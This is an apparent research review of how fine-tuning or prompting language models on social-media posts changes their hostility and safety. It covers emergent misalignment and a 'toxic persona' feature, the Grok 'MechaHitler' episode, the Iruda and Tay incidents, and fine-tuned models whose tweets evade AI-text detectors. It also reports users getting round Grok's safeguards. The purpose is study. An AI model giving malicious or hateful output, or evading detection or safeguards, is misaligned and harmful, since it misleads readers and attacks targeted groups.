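A model trained on pandemic tweets may change because of what people tweeted about the pandemic, because tweets in general are short and often rude, or because any further training disturbs what the model learned earlier. Feldman and colleagues could not separate these causes because their "before" and "during" models differed in size and platform as well as subject. Separating them requires a control corpus, a comparison dataset of similar size and form that lacks the feature under test. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 include one, but none used posts about a single event.

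### Popular tweets and control tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial social media posts damage language models. From a million public tweets, they built two pairs of corpora of about 1.2 million tokens each. In one pair, the "junk" tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while the control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. For the other pair, GPT-4o-mini labelled conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasts about luxury holidays as junk, and informative or well-reasoned tweets as high quality. Human annotators checked a sample of its labels and agreed with 76% of them.

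The researchers continued pretraining four models on these corpora. This badly damaged the models' ability to follow instructions, so the researchers then gave every copy, including the base models, the same extra instruction tuning on 5,000 example requests and answers. The base models' scores therefore include any effect of that tuning and may differ from the scores of the models as their developers released them.

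To measure safety, the team gave each model harmful instructions from the AdvBench test set. GPT-4o rated the risk of each response from 1 to 5, and the team rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 100. Each model's score is its average rating, so a score of 61 doesn't mean that the model complied with 61% of the requests.

| Model | Base | Long, unpopular tweets (control) | Short, popular tweets (junk) | High-quality tweets (control) | Low-quality tweets (junk) |
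|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 74.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 33.8 | 26.2 |

Short, popular tweets raised Llama's score by 27.4 points, while the matching control tweets raised it by 6.6. When the team selected tweets by quality instead, low-quality tweets raised the score by 23.0 points and high-quality tweets by 22.4, so nearly all of the rise came from training on tweets at all. Averaged over the four models, control tweets added about 8 points in both comparisons. Junk tweets added a further 12 points when selected by length and popularity, and about 1 point when selected by quality. These averages are rough because the models reacted so differently. Qwen3 4B, for example, was safer after training on low-quality tweets than on high-quality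 ones.

Length probably explains why the two sets of control tweets had such different effects on Llama. When Xing and colleagues selected tweets by length alone, the score was 61.2 after long tweets and 89.8 after short ones. When they selected by popularity alone, it was 64.8 after unpopular tweets and 71.2 after popular ones. Only 1.3% of the tweets in the collection had more than 100 tokens, so most of the high-quality tweets were presumably much shorter than the long control tweets.

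The team also trained Llama on two other corpora of the same size. Ordinary web text gave a score of 75.2, and randomly chosen tweets gave 83.1. Web text therefore produced nearly two-thirds of the rise that random tweets did (13.8 of 21.7 points). The remaining 7.9 points are the most direct estimate of the platform's effect, but they may be partly noise, because the paper reports only one score for each condition. Random tweets also gave a higher score than either popular or unpopular tweets, which is odd and suggests that results could vary considerably between runs.

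The toxicity of the tweets does not seem to have caused the loss of safety. A classifier gave the short, popular tweets an average toxicity score of 0.052, compared with 0.031 for their controls. The toxicity gap was larger in the quality comparison (0.054 for junk and 0.017 for control), but the junk and control versions of Llama differed by only 0.6 points in risk.

Xing and colleagues also report that junk tweets gave models "dark traits". On a multiple-choice personality test, Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on short, popular tweets, and to 39.7 after training on the control tweets. But Qwen2.5 7B's score barely changed, and Qwen3 4B's fell from 21.5 to 2.1. None of the tests measured how the models portrayed different groups of people, so the experiment concerns a general loss of safe behaviour rather than hostility toward a group. The researchers say their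 design cannot isolate the effect of particular topics, such as conspiracy theories.

### Posts by AI agents and posts by people

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum where AI agents write nearly all the posts. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,000 posts from its first 12 days and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on them. They trained at three strengths, increasing both the passes through the data and the number of trainable parameters each time. As a control, they used the same number of Reddit posts.

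They measured truthfulness as the percentage of correct answers on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. To measure alignment, they had another language model rate answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 100.

| Training | Truthfulness, Moltbook | Truthfulness, Reddit | Alignment, Moltbook | Alignment, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 36.6 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
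| Light | 23.1 | 20.9 | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Medium | 21.2 | 21.3 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Heavy | 18.7 | 21.4 | 92.5 | 86.9 |

Truthfulness fell sharply after training on either Moltbook or Reddit posts, so the AI agents' posts alone don't explain the drop. Most of it appeared with the lightest training. The evidence on alignment is much weaker. Brach and colleagues describe a consistent decline, but the model with the heaviest Moltbook training scored almost the same as the base model, and the scores for medium training have margins of error of 15 to 17 points.

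A classifier found anger to be the main emotion in only 63 of the Moltbook posts (0.03%), so a corpus does not have to be hostile to make a model less truthful. Brach and colleagues attribute the loss of truthfulness to fine-tuning on social media in general. Confirming that would require a third corpus from outside social media, since other kinds of text might have had the same effect.

### Harmless training and toxicity

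Fine-tuning can increase a model's toxicity even when the training data contains no social media posts. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six small assistants on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary requests and answers with no deliberately toxic content. They gave each model 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke toxic replies, and used a hate speech classifier to count the toxic completions. For four of the assistants they could also test the raw text predictor from which the developer had made the assistant:

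| Model | Raw text predictor | Released assistant | After fine-tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

Toxicity also rose in the other two models, from 3.5% to 6.6% in Phi-3 and from 3.9% to 6.4% in Phi-3.5. Harmless training undid most of the developers' reduction in toxicity in Llama 3.1 and the newer Gemma. In the older Gemma, it raised toxicity well above the raw predictor's level.

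The prompts included 100 each about race, gender, age and religion. Adding up the six models' results gives 600 completions for each subject. Toxic completions rose from 19 to 50 for race, from 30 to 57 for gender, from 16 to 29 for age and from 31 to 52 for religion. Hawkins and colleagues don't break these results down further, so they don't show whether the increase was greater for some races or religions than for others.

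If a modern assistant produces more hostile completions about Asians after fine-tuning on pandemic tweets, these results suggest that some of the increase could come from a loss of safety training, which might also have happened after training on recipes. That loss can't explain the results from 2021 to 2023, because GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were raw text predictors and had no safety training to lose.

### Emergent misalignment

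Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data. Researchers discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They used GPT-4o to write questions in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

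The researchers then looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable themes. They listed the features that had become more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the answers changed. The feature with the largest effect responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models.

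Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including unpleasant ones. An unpleasant character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice reduces the loss by making that character more prominent. The model then also acquires the character's other habits.

Hostile tweets could plausibly work the same way, since an unpleasant character might also write them. If so, a model trained on posts that blame Chinese people for a virus would become hostile to groups the posts never mention and give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The r/NoNewNormal model's increased hostility toward Jews may be an example, but antisemitic posts on the forum would be a simpler explanation.

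### Whether human-written text has the same effect

Bad advice written by GPT-4o is very different from tweets, but Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten human-written datasets of code, mathematical solutions and answers to general questions, some good and some bad. Harmful answers appeared after only 5 to 10 training steps, but so did garbled ones. Among models with less than 5% incoherent answers, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on the bad datasets were only slightly and inconsistently worse than those trained on the good ones, and the toxic persona feature stayed mostly inactive.

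Models trained on the human answers gave fewer garbled and fewer harmful responses when GPT-4o had lightly rewritten those answers first. The damage may therefore come from training a model on text unlike its own writing. Tweets are also unlike an assistant's writing, so they might cause similar damage whatever their subject. But none of the ten datasets consisted of hostile posts, and Wang and colleagues do not rule out that more clearly malicious human text could cause true emergent misalignment.

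In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified features that control misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. These included stories about villains, accounts of abuse and domination, and blog posts on political subjects. For three of the models, they built datasets of up to 1,000 of these documents. A language model wrote a matching question for each document, and GPT-4o-mini tidied the formatting while keeping the original content and tone.

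Training on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. In runs with fewer than 10% incoherent answers, the misalignment rate was never above 0.83%. Stronger training raised it to 4.58% in Gemma 3 27B, but by then 32% of the model's answers were incoherent.

The team also had GPT-4o-mini write new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents. After fine-tuning on these pairs, Gemma 3 had a misalignment rate of 10.42%, and 9.58% of its answers were incoherent. The misalignment rate was 3.96% with synthetic pairs based on randomly chosen documents, so the subject matter contributed as well as the style.

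Vetter and colleagues do not establish whether the question-and-answer format or the machine phrasing makes the difference. Their human-written documents had matching questions but still read like web pages rather than answers. Wald and Pfahler trained their models on forum posts paired with comments, which do answer somebody. If the format matters, training on such pairs could be riskier than training on running text, but neither team tested this.

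Training on the raw, human-written documents made the targeted feature more active in 21 of 23 tests, even though the models did not become reliably misaligned. Testing only a model's answers could therefore miss an internal change.

Emergent misalignment is not a good explanation for the results from tweets. A model with emergent misalignment gives harmful answers to innocent questions, whereas AdvBench tests responses to explicitly harmful requests. Ordinary web text also raised Llama's risk score, and that text is unlikely to have strengthened a malicious character. In the older models trained on pandemic posts, hostility mostly appeared in answers about groups discussed in those posts, so direct imitation is enough to explain it.

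### Harm and distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that narrow training switches a model to an evil persona. They argue that harm spreads mainly to prompts that the base model treats as similar to the training data. To measure similarity, they ran the base model on the training prompts and averaged its internal activity. The distance of a new prompt x from the training data is then

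d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

where h(x) is the base model's internal activity for the prompt, written as a list of numbers, and μ is the average for the training data. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a smaller distance means a closer match.

They calculated this distance for 822 real chatbot prompts in 12 combinations of model and dataset. After fine-tuning the models on insecure code or harmful advice, they had GPT-5.4 rate how evil each answer was. Prompts farther from the training data produced less evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73, where −1 means a perfectly reversed ranking. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation was −0.07.

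The figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. The team averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the random variation. They also reported the model layer with the strongest correlation, though they found the same pattern across many layers.

When the researchers simply instructed models to be evil, however, the answers showed no consistent relation to distance, with an average correlation of −0.08. Li and colleagues also rewrote some training data to change its format but not its content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, which supports the view that the form of the training data matters.

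These results are good evidence against a uniform change of character, but they are compatible with a toxic persona feature that fine-tuning activates more strongly on some prompts than on others.

Distance could also help with event corpora, because it gives a rough estimate, before any training, of how far an effect will spread to new prompts, which counting posts can't show. If a model is trained on pandemic tweets, its answers should change most on questions about China or viruses and least on questions about gardening. This prediction is untested, because Li and colleagues used bad advice and insecure code rather than posts.

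### Bias from pretraining

A hostile completion may also reflect something the model learned before fine-tuning. Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 saved versions of models and found that stereotype scores rose early in pretraining and changed little overall after that. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning shifted only some types of bias, and only slightly.

The pretraining text is a likely reason. The model tended to prefer the stereotype in sentence pairs whose stereotyped wording was more common in that text. This relationship appeared within the first 2,000 training steps, while the model was still learning basic language. The model therefore seems to learn stereotypes as it learns which words go together, so removing a single source may not remove them. Leaving Reddit out of one pretraining mixture moved gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks, but moved race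 scores in opposite directions.

Yahia and colleagues also copied internal activity between pretrained models and the assistants made from them. Activity from the pretrained model restored a stereotyped preference about as well as the assistant's own activity did, which suggests that the later training left the underlying associations largely intact.

That study doesn't show that fine-tuning on event posts has little effect. None of its models were trained further on a hostile corpus, and preferring one of two prepared sentences differs from writing an insult. GPT-2's pretraining also ended in 2017, so it can't have taught the model to blame anyone for COVID-19.

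Hawkins and colleagues found that developers had greatly reduced the toxicity of their assistants, but a little harmless fine-tuning often brought it back. If stereotyped associations survive safety training, some of the hostility in a fine-tuned assistant may come from pretraining, with the new posts only weakening the effect of safety training. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies used different models and measures. Still, hostile output after training on hostile posts isn't enough to show that the hostility came from the posts.

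### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared event posts with posts on other subjects by the same people. Such an experiment would start with accounts that posted about an event and collect everything they wrote over the same weeks. It would put their posts about the event in one corpus and their other posts in a second. Fine-tuning on a third corpus of ordinary web text would show the effect of training alone.

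The researchers would need to match the corpora for total size, format and post length, because length strongly affected Llama. They should also use neutral search terms to find the event posts, since searching for "chinavirus" would itself select hostile posts.

Each model would then complete the same prompts about the group that people blamed for the event and about comparable groups. The effect specific to the event is

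(E_g − O_g) − (E_c − O_c)

where E is the rate of hostile completions after training on event posts, O is the rate after training on the same accounts' other posts, g is the blamed group and c is the average for the comparison groups. These invented results show how the calculation works:

| Training text | Hostile completions about the blamed group | Hostile completions about comparison groups |
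|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4% | 3% |
| Ordinary web text | 7% | 6% |
| Same accounts, other subjects | 12% | 10% |
| Same accounts, event posts | 24% | 13% |

The event model scores 20 points higher than the base model on hostility toward the blamed group. Of those, 3 points come from training on any text and 5 from the platform and its users. The event posts add the other 12, but they also raise hostility toward the comparison groups by 3 points, so the effect specific to the blamed group is 9 points. Someone who tested only the base model and the event model would attribute all 20 points to the event posts.

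The experiment would also need repeated runs. Suppose the gap between the blamed group and the others has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs on the same corpus. With five runs on each of the two corpora, the standard error of the event effect would be 3 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or 1.9 points. That would be precise enough to detect an effect of 9 points clearly, but not one of 2 points.

Human raters who don't know which model wrote each completion should judge whether it is hostile, because sentiment scores don't reliably distinguish contempt from a grim subject. Separate tests of tone and of responses to harmful requests would show whether the model had become gloomier or less cautious in general. Running the experiment on both a base model and a model already trained as an assistant would help distinguish hostility learned from the posts from a weakening of the assistant's earlier training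 in restraint.

The event corpus might still have a larger effect simply because posts on other subjects rarely mention the blamed group. Posts about that group by the same accounts from before the event would provide a further control. Collecting them requires full timelines rather than keyword search results. Ahnert and colleagues used such timelines for their weekly models, so most of the method exists.

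## Posts used as prompts, and what deployed chatbots show

Hostile posts can change what a model writes even if nobody trains it on them. A chatbot that answers people on a social network usually receives the posts it is replying to as part of its prompt, and sometimes search results as well. The probability of a completion y can be written as

π_θ(y | x)

where x is the prompt and θ stands for the model's parameters. Training on posts changes θ, while putting posts in the prompt changes x and leaves θ alone.

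Posts in a prompt and posts in fine-tuning data can both make a hostile completion more likely, so the completion alone doesn't show which was responsible. Removing a post from a prompt ends its effect, but deleting it from the corpus after training leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Prompts are also easier to test, because a researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without the posts. Outsiders can rarely do this properly with a commercial chatbot, because the company adds its own instructions, called a system prompt, which users often can't see.

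### Generative exaggeration

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, tested what happens when a model reads a person's posts and then replies as that person. They chose 1,186 X users from a collection of 21 million interactions about the 2024 US election. Six models, two each from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, wrote short replies to tweets these users had answered. In one condition, the prompt described the user only by a score for political leaning. In the other, it gave 30 of the user's tweets, their username and their profile text instead of the score. The researchers did not train any of the models further.

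A reply counted as toxic if the Perspective classifier scored it above 0.6 out of 1. About 5% of the real replies were toxic. All six models produced few toxic replies when given only the leaning score. Toxicity rose when the prompt contained tweets, and Google's two models exceeded the human rate.

The researchers also ranked the toxicity score t of each generated reply against the tweets in its prompt:

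P(t) = (number of the 30 tweets that score t or less) / 30

For most models, the replies' toxicity ranks clustered above the middle. Google's models had a sharp peak at 100%, meaning that the reply was at least as toxic as every tweet in the prompt. Another tweet drawn at random from the same person would be more toxic than the 30 in the prompt only about 3% of the time (1/31). Nudo and colleagues call the models' overstatement of a person's most noticeable traits "generative exaggeration."

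A reply can rank high without being abusive. One that scores 0.10 outranks a tweet that scores 0.05, although both are mild. This is how most of the models could exceed the typical tweet in the prompt and still produce fewer toxic replies than people did. People may also be ruder when answering political tweets than in their other posts, and the researchers ranked only the generated replies, so part of the excess could be normal.

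The exaggeration of political views was more obvious. By the researchers' count, 48% of the real replies took neither party's side. The larger DeepSeek model took neither side in 54% of its replies when given only the leaning score, but in less than 8% when given the tweets. Some partisan hashtags, such as #MAGA, appeared 10 to 15 times as often in its output as in real tweets.

During fine-tuning, a model's loss rises if it overshoots the rate of hostility in its corpus. Posts in a prompt don't have this effect, because no training step compares the reply with them. Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to how developers train models, but they varied only the prompts, so their experiment doesn't test that explanation. It also lacks a condition with only polite tweets, which would show how much of the toxicity came from hostile posts and how much from a more detailed request to impersonate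 someone. Still, the same models were mostly civil without the tweets, which is good evidence that a prompt can bring out toxicity without any new training. The study did not measure hostility toward ethnic or religious groups.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and attacked people with Jewish surnames. According to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

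xAI blamed the prompt. Its explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that an update late on 7 July had brought back obsolete instructions for 16 hours. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. It also described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model", as Ha (2025), in *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'*, reported.

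Outsiders could check only part of this account. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May, after the chatbot inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a published instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI added this instruction the weekend before the incident and removed it on 8 July, but it was not one of the three lines the company later blamed. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison noted that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by experiment, but the explanation quoted by Engadget does not include how often Grok gave hostile replies with and without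 them.

Some reporting also gives reason to doubt that the prompt was the whole cause. Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references appeared without user prompting, and Ha quoted the historian Angus Johnston, who called the company's explanation "easily falsified". If no earlier post in a thread contained an antisemitic meme, Grok must have produced it from its training or found it through a search. CBS News reported that users thought Grok was drawing on far-right troll accounts, which could have happened through either a search or posts in the thread.

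Musk himself blamed the foundation model, the underlying language model that xAI had just cleared. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes his post of 12 July, which said he had spent hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) cites an expert who said that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts. In June, Musk had also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training, and the replies included false claims about deaths from COVID-19 vaccines. Czopek's report does not establish whether xAI had trained on any of these replies by July.

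Most likely, Grok had learned antisemitic tropes in training, as most large models probably have, and the instructions and the threads led it to use them. The outburst started and stopped suddenly, which suggests a change in instructions but doesn't prove it, since a company can also replace the model overnight. No public evidence shows that training on posts about a particular event caused the outburst.

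A related fault in Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, is easier to explain. Willison (2025) quotes the company's statement that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. xAI could hardly have trained the model on a meme that had spread only the day before, so the text must have come from the search results. The company then added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, a change that was publicly visible on GitHub.

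Studies of everyday use also suggest that users' posts matter. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of Grok's public conversations on X, describes toxic replies as rare and usually prompted by users. It also found that users could get around the chatbot's safeguards by presenting toxic content as a matter of style. In *ShareChat* (2025), the toxicity of users' messages and of Grok's replies correlated at roughly 0.5 across 14,380 conversations. This fits the idea that Grok mirrors its users, but the correlation could also arise because some subjects invite abuse from both, or because Grok sometimes quotes an insult to object to it.

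### Iruda and Tay

Training is a more plausible cause of the racist, homophobic and ableist remarks made by Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman. The Korean company Scatter Lab launched Iruda in December 2020, attracted more than 750,000 users within a month, and suspended the chatbot in January 2021.

South Korea's privacy regulator investigated Iruda, so outsiders know much more about its data than about Grok's. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* summarises the findings. Scatter Lab trained the model on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 users of two of its apps. It also built a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, from which Iruda selected its replies. A hostile reply could therefore be a real message that someone had sent to a partner or friend. The trained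 model determined which message Iruda selected.

This design makes it hard to say where the hostility came from. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) reports that Iruda responded to the word "lesbian" with "I really hate them, they look disgusting, and it's creepy". The reply doesn't name a group, so if it came from the database, its writer may have been talking about something else, such as insects, and it became an attack on lesbians only when the model matched it to the question. Searching the database for slurs or group names would not have found it. The model might also have learned to make that match from hostile messages in its training data. The regulator was investigating privacy, and the published summary does not identify the source of any hateful reply.

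Scatter Lab had used keyword filters, but its chief executive admitted that they could not prevent every inappropriate conversation. He also said that Iruda did not immediately learn from its users' messages. Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that the company later decided to discard both the database and the trained model. Removing both possible sources gave no evidence about which one was responsible. According to The Asia Business Daily, a new version with an abuse detector followed in October 2022.

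Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, is the best-known early case. People often cite it as a chatbot that Twitter users taught to be racist. The technology site Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat what they had written, which requires no learning. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says Tay first parroted users and later generated offensive tweets of its own. Those later tweets could have come from learning on users' messages, from the messages Tay was answering at the time, or from its original training.

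Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to *Tay (chatbot)*. Outsiders could read the tweets and identify some that copied a user, but they could not see whether the conversations had changed the underlying system. Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users can make a chatbot publish hostile text, but weak evidence about the effects of training.

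### Fine-tuned models that pass for people

In these three cases, everyone knew that a machine had written the posts. Fine-tuning can make machine-written posts much harder to recognise. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned four models on up to 2,000 tweets from 2019 about random subjects. The models then wrote tweets expressing particular views on 11 controversial subjects, including COVID-19, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They had learned the style of Twitter from the training, but the events and opinions came from the prompts rather than from a corpus of posts about those events.

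The researchers tested detectors on equal numbers of human and generated tweets, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One detector was a RoBERTa classifier that they had trained on output from the very model under test. Another was GPTZero, a commercial product. The table gives their accuracy before and after fine-tuning on the larger set of tweets:

| Model that wrote the tweets | Trained detector, before | Trained detector, after | GPTZero, before | GPTZero, after |
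|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |

Even the trained detector's figures are optimistic, because someone running a covert campaign would not share the model or label its output. When Dawkins and colleagues trained the detector on tweets from the original GPT-4o, it was only 50.5% accurate on tweets from the fine-tuned version. In a study with 250 participants, human readers were 61.2% accurate for the original GPT-4o and 53.9% accurate for the fine-tuned one.

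A detector with 71.6% accuracy would also be of little use on a real platform, where most posts may be human. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is right 71.6% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 358 of the machine-written posts and 2,698 of the human ones, so only 12% of its flags would be correct. Dawkins and colleagues recommend combining such evidence with other signs, such as how often an account posts and whether groups of accounts act together. They expect detection to be easier on sites with longer posts.

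They counted offensive words but did not measure hostile framing. The original GPT-4o used slightly fewer offensive words than people did, and the difference disappeared after fine-tuning. The original models also refused to write some of the tweets more often than the fine-tuned ones. Training on ordinary tweets may therefore remove some of a model's restraint as well as its recognisable style, which would fit the rise in toxicity that Hawkins and colleagues found after fine-tuning on harmless data.

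If such a model wrote posts blaming an ethnic group for an outbreak or an attack, readers could mistake one operator's output for the opinion of many people. The posts could also end up in the next event corpus. A researcher would then count them as public opinion, and a model trained on the corpus would learn a rate of hostility inflated by generated posts. Dawkins and colleagues reduced this risk in their human sample by using only tweets written before March 2022, but that cutoff can't be used to study later events.

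## Choosing and filtering the posts before training

Whether to remove hostile posts before training, so that a model doesn't learn hostility, depends on what the model is for. A researcher who wants to know how Twitter users felt about Chinese people in 2020 needs the hostile tweets, because a model trained on a filtered corpus would make their attitudes seem friendlier than they were. A company that wants a public chatbot to know about the pandemic needs the facts and vocabulary in the same tweets without the insults.

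### What the event studies removed

Researchers studying specific events have mostly cleaned posts to protect privacy and remove repetition. Feldman and colleagues describe no cleaning, and their models' output still contained web links and the account names of Donald Trump and the First Lady. Wald and Pfahler deleted user names, HTML characters and emojis but do not describe removing hostile posts. Both teams wanted to measure bias, so filtering out hostile posts would have defeated their purpose.

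In *COVID-Twitter-BERT*, Müller, Salathé and Kummervold (2020) continued the pretraining of BERT on pandemic tweets so that others could use it to build tools such as chatbots. They started with 160 million tweets that matched keywords such as "wuhan" and "covid". They replaced user names and links with placeholders and turned emojis into words. Removing retweets, duplicates and near-duplicates left 22.5 million tweets. They don't describe a filter for hostility either.

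Removing duplicates can change how hostile a corpus is. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are copies of one hostile slogan and the other 9,000 are all different. Keeping a single copy cuts the slogan from 10% of the corpus to about 0.01%. Deduplication would also remove nearly all copies of a popular appeal against racism.

Feng and colleagues did filter out hate speech before they trained their partisan models, but they were not testing the filter.

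### Broader sampling

A developer can avoid some hostile posts by choosing neutral search terms, without judging posts individually. In the earlier invented example, adding the name of the disease to a hostile hashtag cut the hostile share of the corpus from 51% to 6%.

The model benefits less than you would expect from those figures, because extra tweets about ventilators don't affect which words follow "Chinese people are". Even the model that Feldman and colleagues trained on tweets containing the everyday word "covid" produced decisively negative text about Chinese people.

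The choice of community may matter more, since Wald and Pfahler's r/NoNewNormal model became more hostile toward Jews but their general COVID model did not.

Adding ordinary posts about the group that people blame should help more. Suppose a corpus has 6,000 posts that mention Chinese people, half of them hostile. Adding 14,000 posts about Chinese people from before the event, 10% of them hostile, would lower the hostile share from 50% to 22%. This would have little effect on how the model completes prompts tied to the event, such as "The virus came from", because the older posts contain nothing similar.

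### Word blocklists

A blocklist filter drops any text that contains a listed word. It is easy to run, and anyone can inspect the list, but it misses a great deal. OpenAI used a blocklist of words and offensive subreddits when it collected GPT-2's training text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) scored that collection with the Perspective classifier and found 4.3% of the documents toxic, twice the rate in an open-source imitation. The two collections cover different periods, so the comparison doesn't show that the blocklist was useless. Still, the collection included at least 40,000 documents that users had shared on r/The_Donald, which Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 shared on r/WhiteRights, which it banned.

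Gehman and colleagues also prevented GPT-2 from generating any word on a blocklist of slurs and profanity, then produced 25 completions for each prompt. At least one completion was toxic for 48% of non-toxic prompts without the blocklist and 43% with it, so most of the toxicity that Perspective detected did not depend on the listed words.

Blocklists also differ in what they treat as harmful. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied two of them to web sentences that mention named people. One mostly matched words about sex. The other, a list of hate terms, had "slave", "blacks" and "married to" among its most frequent matches. Filtering with the second list would remove passages about the history of slavery and some wedding announcements.

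The evidence suggests that keyword filters work poorly on posts about events. He and colleagues' 42 search terms and hashtags caught almost none of the anti-Asian hate. A longer list would find more, but one that included "Chinese virus" would also delete tweets that asked people not to use the phrase.

### Toxicity classifiers

A classifier scores each post, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) did this with political tweets while building a dataset to test detectors of AI-written text. They sampled 86,000 tweets by Russian trolls, mostly from 2015 to 2018. The accounts posed as left-wing or right-wing Americans or spread news of invented crises, such as poisoned turkeys.

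Thorat and Caines put five tweets in each prompt and asked commercial chatbots to write another in the same style, but the chatbots often refused because the examples were toxic. The researchers therefore dropped every tweet that scored above 0.1 on Detoxify. Going by their published totals, this removed about 15,000 tweets, or 17.5%. At that rate, 62% of random sets of five would have contained at least one tweet above the cutoff, which helps explain the refusals.

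They then trained small Llama models on the tweets that also passed checks for text quality, such as repetition. Fewer than half of the tweets left after the toxicity filter passed these checks, which removed more than twice as many tweets as the filter had. They built the models to produce text that is hard to detect, and did not test whether filtering reduces hostility.

Gehman and colleagues did test the effect on output. They continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 web documents, choosing non-toxic ones for one copy of the model and toxic ones for another. The table gives the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic completion in 25:

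| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| After non-toxic documents | 23% | 59% |
| After toxic documents | 77% | 96% |

The large difference between the two trained copies is good evidence that the content of the documents mattered, not just the extra training. The measure makes toxicity look more common than it is in single completions. If every non-toxic prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic completion, 48% would correspond to about 2.6% of completions being toxic, and 23% to about 1.0%.

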